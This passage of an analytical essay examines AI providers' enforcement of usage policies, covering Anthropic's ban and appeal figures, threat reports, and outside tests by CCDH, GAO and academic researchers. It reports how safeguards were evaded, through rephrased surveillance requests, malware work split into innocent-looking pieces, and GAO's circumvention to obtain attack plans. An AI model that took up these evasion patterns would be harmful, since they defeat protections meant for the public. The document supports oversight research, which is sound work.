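The provider seems to act more than three times as fast against copying, although it treats accounts with the same volume identically.

Comparing resale networks with organised scam networks would be fairer. Both use many accounts, send a lot of traffic and replace accounts after bans, but resale mainly costs the provider money while scams mainly hurt strangers. For each network, the provider could publish the dates of the first violation, first flag and ban, along with the access route and request volume. If it usually closed resale networks within five days and scam networks of similar size within 20, the gap would be hard to explain without its commercial interests. It would also need to estimate what share of each kind it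 catches, because networks it never catches don't appear in the average.

A provider can favour one rule over another by acting on it faster, requiring less evidence or assigning more staff. It might ban suspected resellers when it is 60% sure but wait until it is 95% sure before banning someone for harassment, or assign 50 investigators to copying and five to fraud. To judge whether a provider favours some rules, outsiders would therefore need to know the dates of enforcement, the share of bans under each rule that were correct, and the staff hours spent on each. They would also need to know when the safety team asked for a change to a popular feature and how long the company took to make it.

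## What enforcement figures and threat reports show

AI companies publish two main kinds of evidence about their enforcement. A transparency report gives totals, such as how many accounts a company banned in six months, without describing individual cases. A threat report describes a few cases in detail but usually leaves out the totals. The two kinds of report cover almost separate parts of a company's enforcement work. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, while its September 2026 threat report describes about 40 operations.

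### Anthropic's bans, appeals and overturns

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The last two columns are worked out from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
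| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, but the number of bans overturned rose 25-fold. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore rose from 3.3% to 10.6%, a change far too large to come from rounding.

Anthropic may have been making more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more careful or more lenient, or it may have started banning people for something easier to disprove. If 52,000 of the 2026 appeals concerned the same sorts of bans as before and succeeded at the old rate, the other 346,000 would need a success rate of about 11.6% to bring the total number of successful appeals to 42,000. Anthropic could therefore have enforced its old rules exactly as before, and all the extra overturned bans could have come from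 a new check on, say, where users live. The totals fit this explanation as well as they fit a general decline in accuracy.

The success rate may be higher than 10.6%, because Anthropic doesn't say whether its count of appeals includes those still waiting for a decision. If the count includes 100,000 appeals that were still waiting at the end of June, 14% of the decided appeals succeeded.

The totals also don't show how many of the appeals a human read. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 398,000 appeals would take about 100 full-time reviewers the full six months.

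### How many of the bans were wrong?

The simplest estimate is to count only the overturned bans as wrong, which gives 42,000, or 0.4% of all 11.4 million bans. If everyone Anthropic banned was instead as likely to be innocent as the people who appealed, 10.6% of the bans were wrong, or 1.2 million.

Neither figure is a strict minimum or maximum for the number of wrongful bans in the first half of 2026. Some of the 42,000 may have broken a rule but been given a second chance, or persuaded the developer to reinstate them. Others may have won appeals against bans from 2025, which belong in the previous period's total. The number of wrongful bans could therefore be below 42,000, though it's probably well above, because many innocent people never appeal.

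The estimate of 1.2 million is probably too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. But it also assumes that reviewers reinstated every innocent person who appealed. If they reinstated only 60% of them, then 70,000 of the people who appealed, or 17.6%, were innocent. Applying that rate to all bans gives 2 million.

The table also includes an estimate based on the made-up rates from the earlier appeals example, in which 30% of innocent people appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed.

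| Assumption | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| Only overturned bans were wrong | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 30% of innocent users appeal, and 60% of those succeed | 233,000 | 2.0% |
| All banned users are innocent as often as appeals succeed | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
| The same, but reviewers reject 40% of innocent people who appeal | 2 million | 17.6% |

The second row's logic seems the most realistic, but its estimate is very sensitive to the inputs. If only 10% of innocent people appeal, the estimate rises from 233,000 to 700,000. Anthropic could replace the guess with a measurement by having fresh reviewers examine a random sample of bans, including ones nobody appealed.

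Anthropic's figures also omit bans it reversed without an appeal. Under the Santa Clara Principles, companies should count these separately, but Anthropic lists only "appeal overturns". It restored more than 60 accounts at the Argentine company Belo in April, and the total may include these as more than 60 overturns, as one, or not at all.

### Why did bans rise eightfold?

Anthropic published the 11.4 million without an explanation. There are several possible ones:

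- More people used Claude. With eight times as many accounts and the same share of violators, Anthropic would have banned eight times as many. It doesn't publish the number of accounts next to the number of bans.
- Resellers and scammers registered more fake accounts. A thousand accounts that one program opens in an afternoon count as a thousand bans.
- Banned users came back. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes one person in rural Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news.
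- Anthropic looked for more violations or acted on weaker evidence. For example, it bans accounts that fail its identity checks.
- More people really did misuse Claude.

The new total equals about 63,000 bans a day, up from about 7,900. Spending five minutes reviewing each account would take around 650 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Software therefore probably makes most of the decisions, or staff approve them in large batches.

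Fake accounts may well be the biggest part of the increase, but the public evidence is mixed. Anthropic has tied tens of thousands of accounts to named distillation campaigns, which is well under 1% of 11.4 million. For fake accounts to be the biggest part, most of them would have to belong to networks that Anthropic hasn't described.

The appeals also suggest that the increase in bans was not just abandoned fake accounts. If nobody had appealed the additional bans, appeals would have stayed near 52,000, but they rose at almost exactly the same rate as bans. Either many of the newly banned accounts belonged to real people who wanted them back, or the networks were appealing too, which takes little effort if a language model writes the appeals. The increase in overturns suggests that real people were at least a substantial minority.

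Anthropic may also have changed what it counts. For the first half of 2025, it described the banned accounts as violating its usage policy. For the second half, it added its consumer terms, commercial terms and regional restrictions to that description. If the count broadened along with the description, this could explain part of the rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million. It can't explain the later jump to 11.4 million, because the wording stayed the same.

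The age of each account when Anthropic banned it would help distinguish these explanations. Banning an account within an hour of registration mostly keeps out an unwanted sign-up, while banning one after a year of ordinary use probably means somebody loses work they care about. A breakdown of bans by rule, and by free and paid plans, would also help.

### Child-abuse reports

Reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children look easier to compare. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic lists 15,079 reports and OpenAI lists 126,597.

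Several differences between the companies would raise OpenAI's total even if both treated identical uploads the same way, so the eightfold gap doesn't measure their relative vigilance or how dangerous their users are. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. People can make pictures with ChatGPT, whereas Claude still had no image generation in September, according to Anthropic. OpenAI also scans API customers' images, which Anthropic may not do.

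Even Anthropic's own figures are hard to compare over time, because the unit changes. Anthropic counted 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. Its figure of 15,079 for early 2026 counts reports, and one report can contain several files. The difference in units hardly matters at OpenAI, whose 126,597 reports contained 126,226 pieces of content, but Anthropic hasn't published both numbers for the same period.

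In August 2025 Anthropic described only hash-matching. By January 2026 it had added classifiers, so better detection may also explain some of the increase from 613 to 5,005.

In the latest figures, hash-matching produced 12,614 of the reports, a classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018, and another 193 concerned matters such as grooming and trafficking. The remaining 254 reports are unexplained. The classifier therefore produced about one in seven of the reports from the two image-detection methods. A provider that relied on hash-matching alone would have missed those, and perhaps others that the classifier missed too. The breakdown gives outsiders a rough idea of how much one tool adds to another, though it still doesn't measure recall.

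Child abuse reports also show how little a ban total indicates about serious violations. Even if each of Anthropic's 15,079 reports had led it to ban a different account, those bans would make up only about 0.13% of its total. Anthropic could double or halve its effort against the worst offenders without visibly changing that total.

### EU reports and what other companies disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online services to publish reports on their content moderation, using standard templates. OpenAI has published reports for 2024 and 2025, which matter because its main transparency page has no totals for bans, appeals or overturned decisions.

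A transparency report filed under EU law may not cover a whole service. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the law, and its overview doesn't list those parts. Anthropic also says the EU's templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. They suit some of the enforcement it describes, such as having its search provider remove web addresses with illegal content, much better than they suit a ban for something said in a private chat.

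The figures in these reports aren't comparable with Anthropic's worldwide totals because they cover a different region, a different number of months and only part of the service. So subtracting them from the worldwide totals wouldn't give the number of bans outside Europe.

Other companies' figures are similarly hard to compare. OpenAI's weekly bans of linked accounts, which run from thousands to tens of thousands, cover only its campaign against distillation, so they can't be set directly against Anthropic's average of about 440,000 bans a week. Meta's prevalence estimates describe posts on Facebook and Instagram, not requests to its AI models. The count of accounts removed over Grok's sexual images came from Indian government sources rather than from xAI.

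Google and Microsoft also publish threat intelligence. Google has released a tracker of adversarial distillation, and in July 2026 Microsoft described a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi that also appears in one of Anthropic's cases. These publications help security teams, but they don't show what share of violators either company bans.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an independent comparison of AI developers, gave them an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in the previous edition. The researchers had added questions and companies, so the lower average doesn't mean that every developer became more secretive. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle. The researchers attribute this to large companies wanting to avoid a bad ranking but having little reason to aim for a good one.

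These overall scores also cover subjects such as training data, so xAI's 14 does not measure enforcement, and a developer could score well while publishing nothing about its bans. The index did find that what happens after release, including how people use the models, is among the subjects companies are least open about.

A second comparison focuses on the period after release. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed 13 providers and more than 150 documents, and measured four practices, including the reporting of incidents and policy violations.

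### How companies choose cases for threat reports

Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse". It picked the most notable and novel activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates to September 10, includes nine influence operations, but its section on scams has only one case, a network of fake dating apps. Ordinary fraud is probably far more common than covert propaganda but less interesting as a case study.

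OpenAI's choices about what to report may also reflect its own interests. Its June 2026 report covers two campaigns from China. One blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices. The other criticised American technology policy and had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Few people saw either campaign, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. OpenAI reasonably argues that the choice of target matters more than the size of the audience, but a campaign with an equally small audience that attacked an unrelated industry, such as dairy, might not have got its own report.

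Threat reports cover only selected cases, so it is hard to tell from them whether providers treat countries alike. All six cases about conventional weapons in Anthropic's report involve people in China, Russia or Yemen. Anthropic's policy forbids weapons work in general, but the report doesn't show whether it looks as hard for an American or German company that designs missiles without permission.

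Some of Anthropic's bans are evidence against the suspicion that it acts only against Washington's rivals. It banned an account that it linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates, a close US partner, another that was building surveillance tools for a company apparently based in Israel and Singapore, and several linked to an Iranian opposition movement. These cases show that Anthropic acts against such users at least sometimes, but not that it catches them as often as it catches users linked to Washington's rivals.

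### How the cases came to light and how long they lasted

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains seven case studies, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) contains one more. The table compares both with the June and September reports.

| Report | Cases | How the investigation began | Number of accounts | Length of misuse |
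|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | 7 | Explained for one case, a lead from Meta | One in two cases, otherwise "a cluster", "a set" or similar | No totals, though some cases include dates |
| OpenAI, June | 2 | No explanation | "A cluster" in each | No figure |
| OpenAI, August | 1 | An investigation of AI-generated posts | "A cluster" | No figure |
| Anthropic, September | About 40 | Mostly internal detection or investigations, with a few tips | Given in many cases | Given in a few |

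Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI about how it found its cases. Of the nine influence operations it reported, Anthropic found seven through its own detection or investigations. The outside project All Eyes on Wagner pointed it to the eighth, which fed Russian propaganda to a radio station in the Central African Republic. The ninth, in Kenya, came from an OpenAI tip about users who had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier enforcement.

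"Internal investigations" could still mean several things. A classifier might have flagged the account, or an investigator might have searched for people mentioned in a news article. The difference affects consistency, because screening everyone's traffic with a classifier treats users more evenly than searching for people in the news.

The timing of enforcement is even less clear. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI eventually banned the account, but it doesn't say when, or whether it had left the account open to learn more or hadn't noticed the first request.

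Readers can sometimes use other dates to work out the minimum time an operation ran before it was disrupted. In one of Anthropic's cases, a French advertising company ran about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic dates signs of coordination to September 11, 2025, when several sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes. Since the report covers activity disrupted from December onwards, at least 11 weeks passed between those articles and the end of the operation. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles, though most drew little response.

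Enforcement also came late in other cases. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local models and keeps working without Claude. In Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software and had already test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

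Averaging the delays in these cases wouldn't show how long enforcement typically takes. A quick ban is unlikely to become a case study, since an account that lasts ten minutes leaves little to describe. Threat reports may therefore make enforcement look slower than it usually is. They can also omit the slowest cases, because the provider hasn't found them yet.

It would also help if providers gave the dates of the first violation, the first flag and the ban, and noted any deliberate delay. They could withhold that note until the case is over.

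### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of these accounts, and investigators found others. The researchers summarised what each account had done, then matched its actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude had contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

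The data are good for describing how these people used Claude. About two-thirds (560) used it to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The best-known finding is that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter version for a general audience, presents this rise as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous.

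The sample makes it hard to tell whether banned users have become more dangerous. It includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which favours people who had used Claude heavily before Anthropic stopped them. Suppose 600 low-risk and 300 higher-risk accounts leave enough detail in the first half of the year, so that 33% are higher-risk. In the second half, the same numbers of people do the same things, but Anthropic now bans most beginners after their first few requests. If only 236 low-risk accounts now leave enough detail, while all 300 higher-risk accounts still do, the higher-risk share rises to 56% although nobody has become more dangerous.

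Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. They also note that attempts to discover accounts inside a network became more common, while phishing became less common. This shift supports their interpretation, but faster bans could produce the same shift. The risk score draws partly on Anthropic's classifiers, so changes to the classifiers could also affect it.

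The study also found that 80% of the users misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that those who relied on the API were about as risky as those who used the chat app. These figures don't show whether Anthropic detects misuse equally well on every access route, because the 832 users include only those it caught. It could have missed most of the hackers who used the API, and the ones it caught could still have ordinary risk scores. Claude Code's large share may mean that hackers prefer it, that Anthropic monitors it better, or that it leaves the most detailed records.

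The 832 accounts also don't show how many people Anthropic bans for hacking. The researchers describe them as a subset of the accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned, but don't give the total, so readers can't tell whether the study covers most of Anthropic's cyber bans or a small fraction.

### Why a list of caught cases can't give recall

A threat report lists only some of the violators a provider caught and none of those it missed, so readers can't use it to calculate recall, the share of all violators that the provider caught. A provider that caught 40 operations out of 50 could publish the same report as one that caught 40 out of 4,000. A long report may result from excellent detection or from an unusually large number of criminals among the provider's users. A provider that reports no cases may have honest users or may not be looking for violations.

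The operations a provider misses probably also differ from those it catches. Some users are easy to detect. According to OpenAI, a few workers in a Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Iranian propagandists hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. Discussing biology, Anthropic points out that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated users, while skilled ones make their work look harmless. A recall figure based on careless offenders would therefore overstate the share of careful ones that a provider catches.

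This also limits what Anthropic can claim about its newest models. It reports finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and credits strong safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, especially since Zhipu's staff gave up on Fable because of them. But Fable launched on June 9, so it was available for less than three of the roughly nine months the report covers, and the general public has no access to Mythos. The finding also doesn't rule out activity that both the safeguards and the investigators missed.

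Anthropic found seven of nine influence operations (78%) itself. That percentage doesn't measure its internal recall, because the nine exclude any operation that both Anthropic and its informants missed.

Tips could give a better estimate if providers published what they already knew when each tip arrived. If outside investigators reported 20 operations and the provider had already banned eight of them, its recall would be about 40% for operations that outsiders can see. That figure wouldn't cover misuse that leaves no public trace, such as a private search for a poison recipe. It would also be too high if the outsiders and the provider tended to notice the same conspicuous operations. Despite these limits, it would be a measurement, and the provider already has the information needed to make it.

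### What threat reports do establish

Each case shows that a provider enforces a rule at least some of the time. The September report describes about ten violations of Anthropic's rule against surveillance, all of which led to bans. Before then, outsiders may not have known whether Anthropic ever enforced that rule.

The cases also show that once Anthropic has attributed serious misuse to someone, it bans every account it can link to the operation. In one case it linked nine accounts to a Russian team designing a swarm of attack drones, although eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. This suggests that in grave cases Anthropic enforces its policy against people, as far as it can identify them, rather than against individual accounts. The cases don't show whether another team would have lost its accounts for the same work, since anyone who received only a warning would be unlikely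 to appear in the report.

A provider's admissions of failure are the most convincing parts of its threat reports, because it gains little by inventing them. In cases involving Chinese security services, Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". Claude refused one user's request to identify citizens for police "control" but complied after the user rephrased it. In another case, it helped across many sessions without any intervention. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less well when the developer split the job into small, innocent-looking pieces. These cases are direct evidence of inconsistency, though they concern the model's behavior more than Anthropic's decisions about whom to ban.

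Anthropic also admits that one of its bans failed within days. In May 2026 it banned a service that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, some of them for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The operator came back, and its customers kept reaching Claude through other companies with zero-data-retention agreements. Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published the report.

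Outsiders can check some of the claims in threat reports. Anthropic lists web domains, network addresses and social media accounts for many of its cases, and it found a post by the Russian outlet Sputnik Africa that exactly matched text from Claude. In the August case, OpenAI sampled 36 articles on the website of a supposed research institute and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, a comparison anyone can repeat. But outsiders cannot check which ChatGPT or Claude account produced a public post, or when the company first had reason to act, because that evidence is in the company's private records.

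## Testing enforcement from outside

Researchers who can't see a provider's records can gather evidence by sending requests to a model, searching the provider's store for forbidden products, or opening accounts and waiting to see how the provider treats them.

Nearly all published tests are refusal tests, which check whether a model helps with a forbidden request. Product tests check whether a chatbot that breaks the rules stays available to the public, and account tests check whether the provider warns, restricts or bans a person who breaks them. The results can differ because a model may refuse to help someone build a bomb even though nobody ever reviews that person's account, or may help with a fraud before the provider bans the user an hour later.

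### Tests of whether the model refuses

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that also counted Grok's sexualised images, ran the most widely reported test with CNN. In November and December 2025, their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys interested in violence and tried ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that eight of the ten would help.

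According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76%. Gizmodo's criticism that the findings looked limited in scope and statistical rigour is fair. The percentages count individual responses, several from each scenario, so the sample is smaller than it looks. But sampling error could not plausibly account for the difference between Perplexity and Claude.

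The headline figures measure only the answers the researchers received, not whether providers acted against the accounts. Perplexity could have banned all the fake teenagers' accounts the next morning and still scored 100%. The researchers missed an opportunity, because their accounts showed clear signs of violent intent and they could have recorded whether any provider reacted.

Several companies said they had since made changes. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying the company "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified", but Meta didn't specify the fix. Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models, according to a Verge article in The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers and to the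 fictional nature of its characters.

A new model doesn't necessarily fix the failures found in an earlier one. In an earlier test, CCDH asked two generations of OpenAI's models the same kinds of questions about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. Its slides, published by the EU website Better Internet for Kids (2026), show harmful content in 53% of GPT-5's responses and 43% of its predecessor's. To confirm a fix, researchers would have to repeat the original scenarios and add similar new ones, because a company can easily patch the exact examples reported in the news.

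In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. It randomly assigned each one to a scenario, either a bomb attack with mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced feasible plans in under 12 hours each. Safeguards reacted in every test, but GAO always got around them using common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

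ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that GAO ran the experiment once on each platform and didn't disclose which platform produced which plan. One successful attempt proves that safeguards can fail, but not how often they do. The results also can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO didn't test them all on the same task.

The most frustrating part of GAO's results table for anyone interested in enforcement is a row that records only whether each platform did any of three things: deny requests, remove information or suspend the account. All four did at least one, but a refusal and a suspension are very different responses to someone planning a bombing. GAO could have reported these separately without helping any attacker. The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, and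 GAO shared its findings with them on request.

Journalists can also run refusal tests without involving a real victim. In October 2026 the Guardian asked chatbots to remove the hijab from a picture of an AI-generated Muslim woman. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok complied, Gemini did so when asked to make her look more "western", and Claude declined. It isn't obvious that this edit broke any company's rules, particularly as the woman wasn't real, so a tester who wants to measure enforcement should first identify the rule the request would break.

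Research on refusals is still expanding. In November 2026 the Christchurch Call Foundation, set up after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, presented a benchmark called Elevate. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes how the foundation tested 11 chatbots on the risk that they radicalise someone who brings them a grievance. This benchmark also measures how the model behaves, not what the provider does about the user.

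### Products that stay available

Outside researchers can inspect the "custom GPTs" that users publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. These are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, files and connections to other services. OpenAI reviews them before publication, partly with software and partly by hand.

In *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues collected 821 custom GPTs by searching for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and were able to test 782 of them. GPT-4o wrote five direct questions for each one, based on its title and description, then judged the answers against the researchers' more detailed version of OpenAI's rules. A custom GPT failed if any answer broke a rule.

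By that standard, 459 of them (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic GPTs and 7.4% for cybersecurity GPTs. The researchers searched for the kinds of GPT most likely to break the three rules, so these rates aren't estimates for the whole store.

Because the pass mark is strict, the judge's accuracy matters. If GPT-4o wrongly marked 2.5% of acceptable answers as violations, about 12% of compliant GPTs would fail at least one of five questions. Only 7.4% of GPTs failed on cybersecurity, which suggests that the judge's error rate was below 2.5%, at least on that subject. The researchers also checked the judge against 40 answers labelled by a person, and it achieved a high F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.975. But the sample was small and included only answers to direct questions. When three of the researchers labelled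 answers to indirect questions, such as requests presented as fiction, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. The researchers left such questions out of the main study.

To compare the custom GPTs with ordinary ChatGPT, the researchers also put 688 of the question sets to plain GPT-4. In that group, 382 custom GPTs had failed, and plain GPT-4 also failed on the questions put to 348 of them. For most academic GPTs, the test in effect measures whether the model refuses a request. A homework GPT that writes a student's essay does what ChatGPT itself would do, so it would be odd for OpenAI to remove the GPT and leave ChatGPT unchanged.

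The romantic GPTs are better evidence of weak enforcement. OpenAI's rule at the time banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", so these GPTs broke the rule regardless of what they said to users. Anyone, including OpenAI, could find them by searching the store for "girlfriend".

Cost doesn't explain the gap either. Testing all 782 cost $10.06, a little over one cent each, while Rodriguez and colleagues put five minutes of human review at about $1.25.

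The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI, which replied after five days. It expressed interest and directed them to a public form for reporting each GPT separately, which wasn't practical for hundreds of GPTs. Two weeks later, seven had disappeared, or 1.5% if the email covered all 459. The email may not have been the reason, since OpenAI might have removed some anyway and developers can delete their own GPTs.

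Random selection would answer that question without requiring anyone to break a rule. Researchers could find 200 GPTs whose titles and descriptions plainly violate a policy, report a random 100 of them through the official form, and compare how many in each group are gone after a month. If 10% of the reported GPTs and 1% of the others are gone, reporting works, but only slightly. The researchers should then report the rest. They should exclude anything dangerous from the experiment and report it immediately. One of the seven that disappeared, for example, offered sexual guidance to teenagers.

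*Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025), a smaller check of the same store, looked at privacy policies. OpenAI requires custom GPTs that send data to outside services to link to one, and the paper found accessible policies for 92 of 109 outside domains. Some of the other links were broken, some led only to a homepage, and one was an unfilled placeholder. Software can easily check whether a link works, so OpenAI either skipped this check or didn't repeat it after publication. A working link doesn't prove that the policy is truthful, and OpenAI did not review the content.

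### Audits of moderation tools

Outsiders can also test some of the classifiers that raise flags, because several companies offer them as separate services. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to hate-speech detectors from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw. The queries came from four existing datasets of texts that people had labelled.

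All five tools relied too much on words that name a group, such as "black". They missed hatred expressed without slurs or names, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged replies that argued against hatred, slurs that a group had reclaimed, and texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. A tool can therefore miss abuse aimed at a group while flagging what its members write about themselves. OpenAI's and Amazon's tools did slightly better than the others.

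These are errors in flags rather than bans. Customers of such a service choose their own thresholds and may have people check the results. But Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI's tool also filters hate speech in ChatGPT, so its errors may affect which ChatGPT users come to a reviewer's attention. Outsiders can't see whether reviewers correct those errors.

Most research of this kind uses English. Hartmann and colleagues mention exceptions in Hindi and Arabic and say that such studies often find worse performance outside English. The lack of testing in other languages is probably the most useful gap to fill for a provider that operates worldwide. Filling it is fairly easy, because researchers can translate a labelled dataset and run both versions through the same tool on the same day.

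### Why researchers rarely test account sanctions

Testing whether a provider bans people for breaking its rules requires breaking them, which most major providers' terms forbid even for research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the work that exposes flaws in their models, such as attempts to get around safeguards. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* found that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, so a provider that strictly enforced its policy would also block researchers testing its enforcement.

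Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most details to protect the people involved. The one case they describe is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded subscriptions, and opening new accounts was difficult because the company also blocked payment cards and email addresses.

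The same paper describes OpenAI's enforcement against researchers as "often lax". If so, most people who broke its rules for research kept their accounts and a few didn't, which looks inconsistent. But this evidence is informal and comes from conversations among researchers who took the risk, so it leaves out those the terms discouraged. We also don't know whether the people who lost their accounts had done something worse.

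Fear of a ban also changes what researchers study and how they share it. According to Longpre and colleagues, some pick milder subjects, delay publication or share results only with close contacts. Many prefer Meta's Llama because they can run it on their own computers, where nobody can suspend them. This lets them test what the model refuses to do, but not how a developer sanctions users who break its policies.

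Legal risk also deters researchers. In the United States, a company could sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. OpenAI has argued in court that the New York Times' research into its model, done for a copyright lawsuit, amounted to hacking.

A careless account test can also hurt people who never agreed to take part. A convincing fake threat could send the police to someone's house or take investigators away from a real threat. If a provider links the test accounts to a university's network, it may ban students who use the same connection. Testing whether a model will write a weapon recipe can also leave the tester with a working one.

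### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose that providers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a provider wouldn't sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would have to avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They might also have to keep details of the flaws confidential for a set period, usually 90 days.

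The protection depends on what someone actually did, so a criminal who defrauds people doesn't qualify by claiming to be a researcher. This test works well in lawsuits, where a court can look back at all the evidence, but less well for account sanctions, where the provider may have to decide within hours whether a user who wants malware is a researcher or a criminal.

The proposal offers two ways to deal with this, and a provider could adopt both. The first is for universities or non-profits to approve researchers in advance and give them access through the institution's API keys, which makes the institution responsible for any misuse. But a provider could choose only friendly partners, and independent testers like Southen might not have an institution to vouch for them. The second is an independent appeal after a suspension, which is open to anyone but leaves researchers without access while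 they wait.

The most important condition is that the company shouldn't decide alone who is acting in good faith. When the proposal came out in March 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision in their existing safe harbours, which covered traditional security research. OpenAI had responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the proposal described the scope as ambiguous.

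These promises also can't protect researchers from prosecution, because a company can waive only its own right to sue. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, so researchers would need protection from the government too.

The newer access programmes for cybersecurity professionals don't add protection for researchers who break a rule on purpose to see how the developer responds, since members of Anthropic's programme still have to follow the full usage policy.

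### A lawful test of account enforcement

A technical safe harbour would spoil an account test if the provider applied it to the test accounts, because the test is meant to find out whether the provider suspends them. The agreement should instead protect the researchers, their real accounts and their institution, and leave the test accounts to the provider's ordinary enforcement process.

Suppose a university wants to know whether a provider enforces its phishing rule equally in English and Portuguese. A few people in the provider's legal department sign an agreement on which rule the test covers, how many accounts it uses and when it ends. The university gives the list of accounts to an outside trustee. Reviewers and the engineers who run the classifiers don't see the list, because they might enforce the rule more carefully if they knew which accounts were part of the test. Before the provider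 refers anyone to the police, it asks the trustee whether the account is on the list. The agreement also has to let the university publish the result even if the provider dislikes it.

The testers then need behaviour that the provider would treat as a violation but that can't hurt anyone. No single stand-in does everything.

| Harmless stand-in | What it can test | Its weakness |
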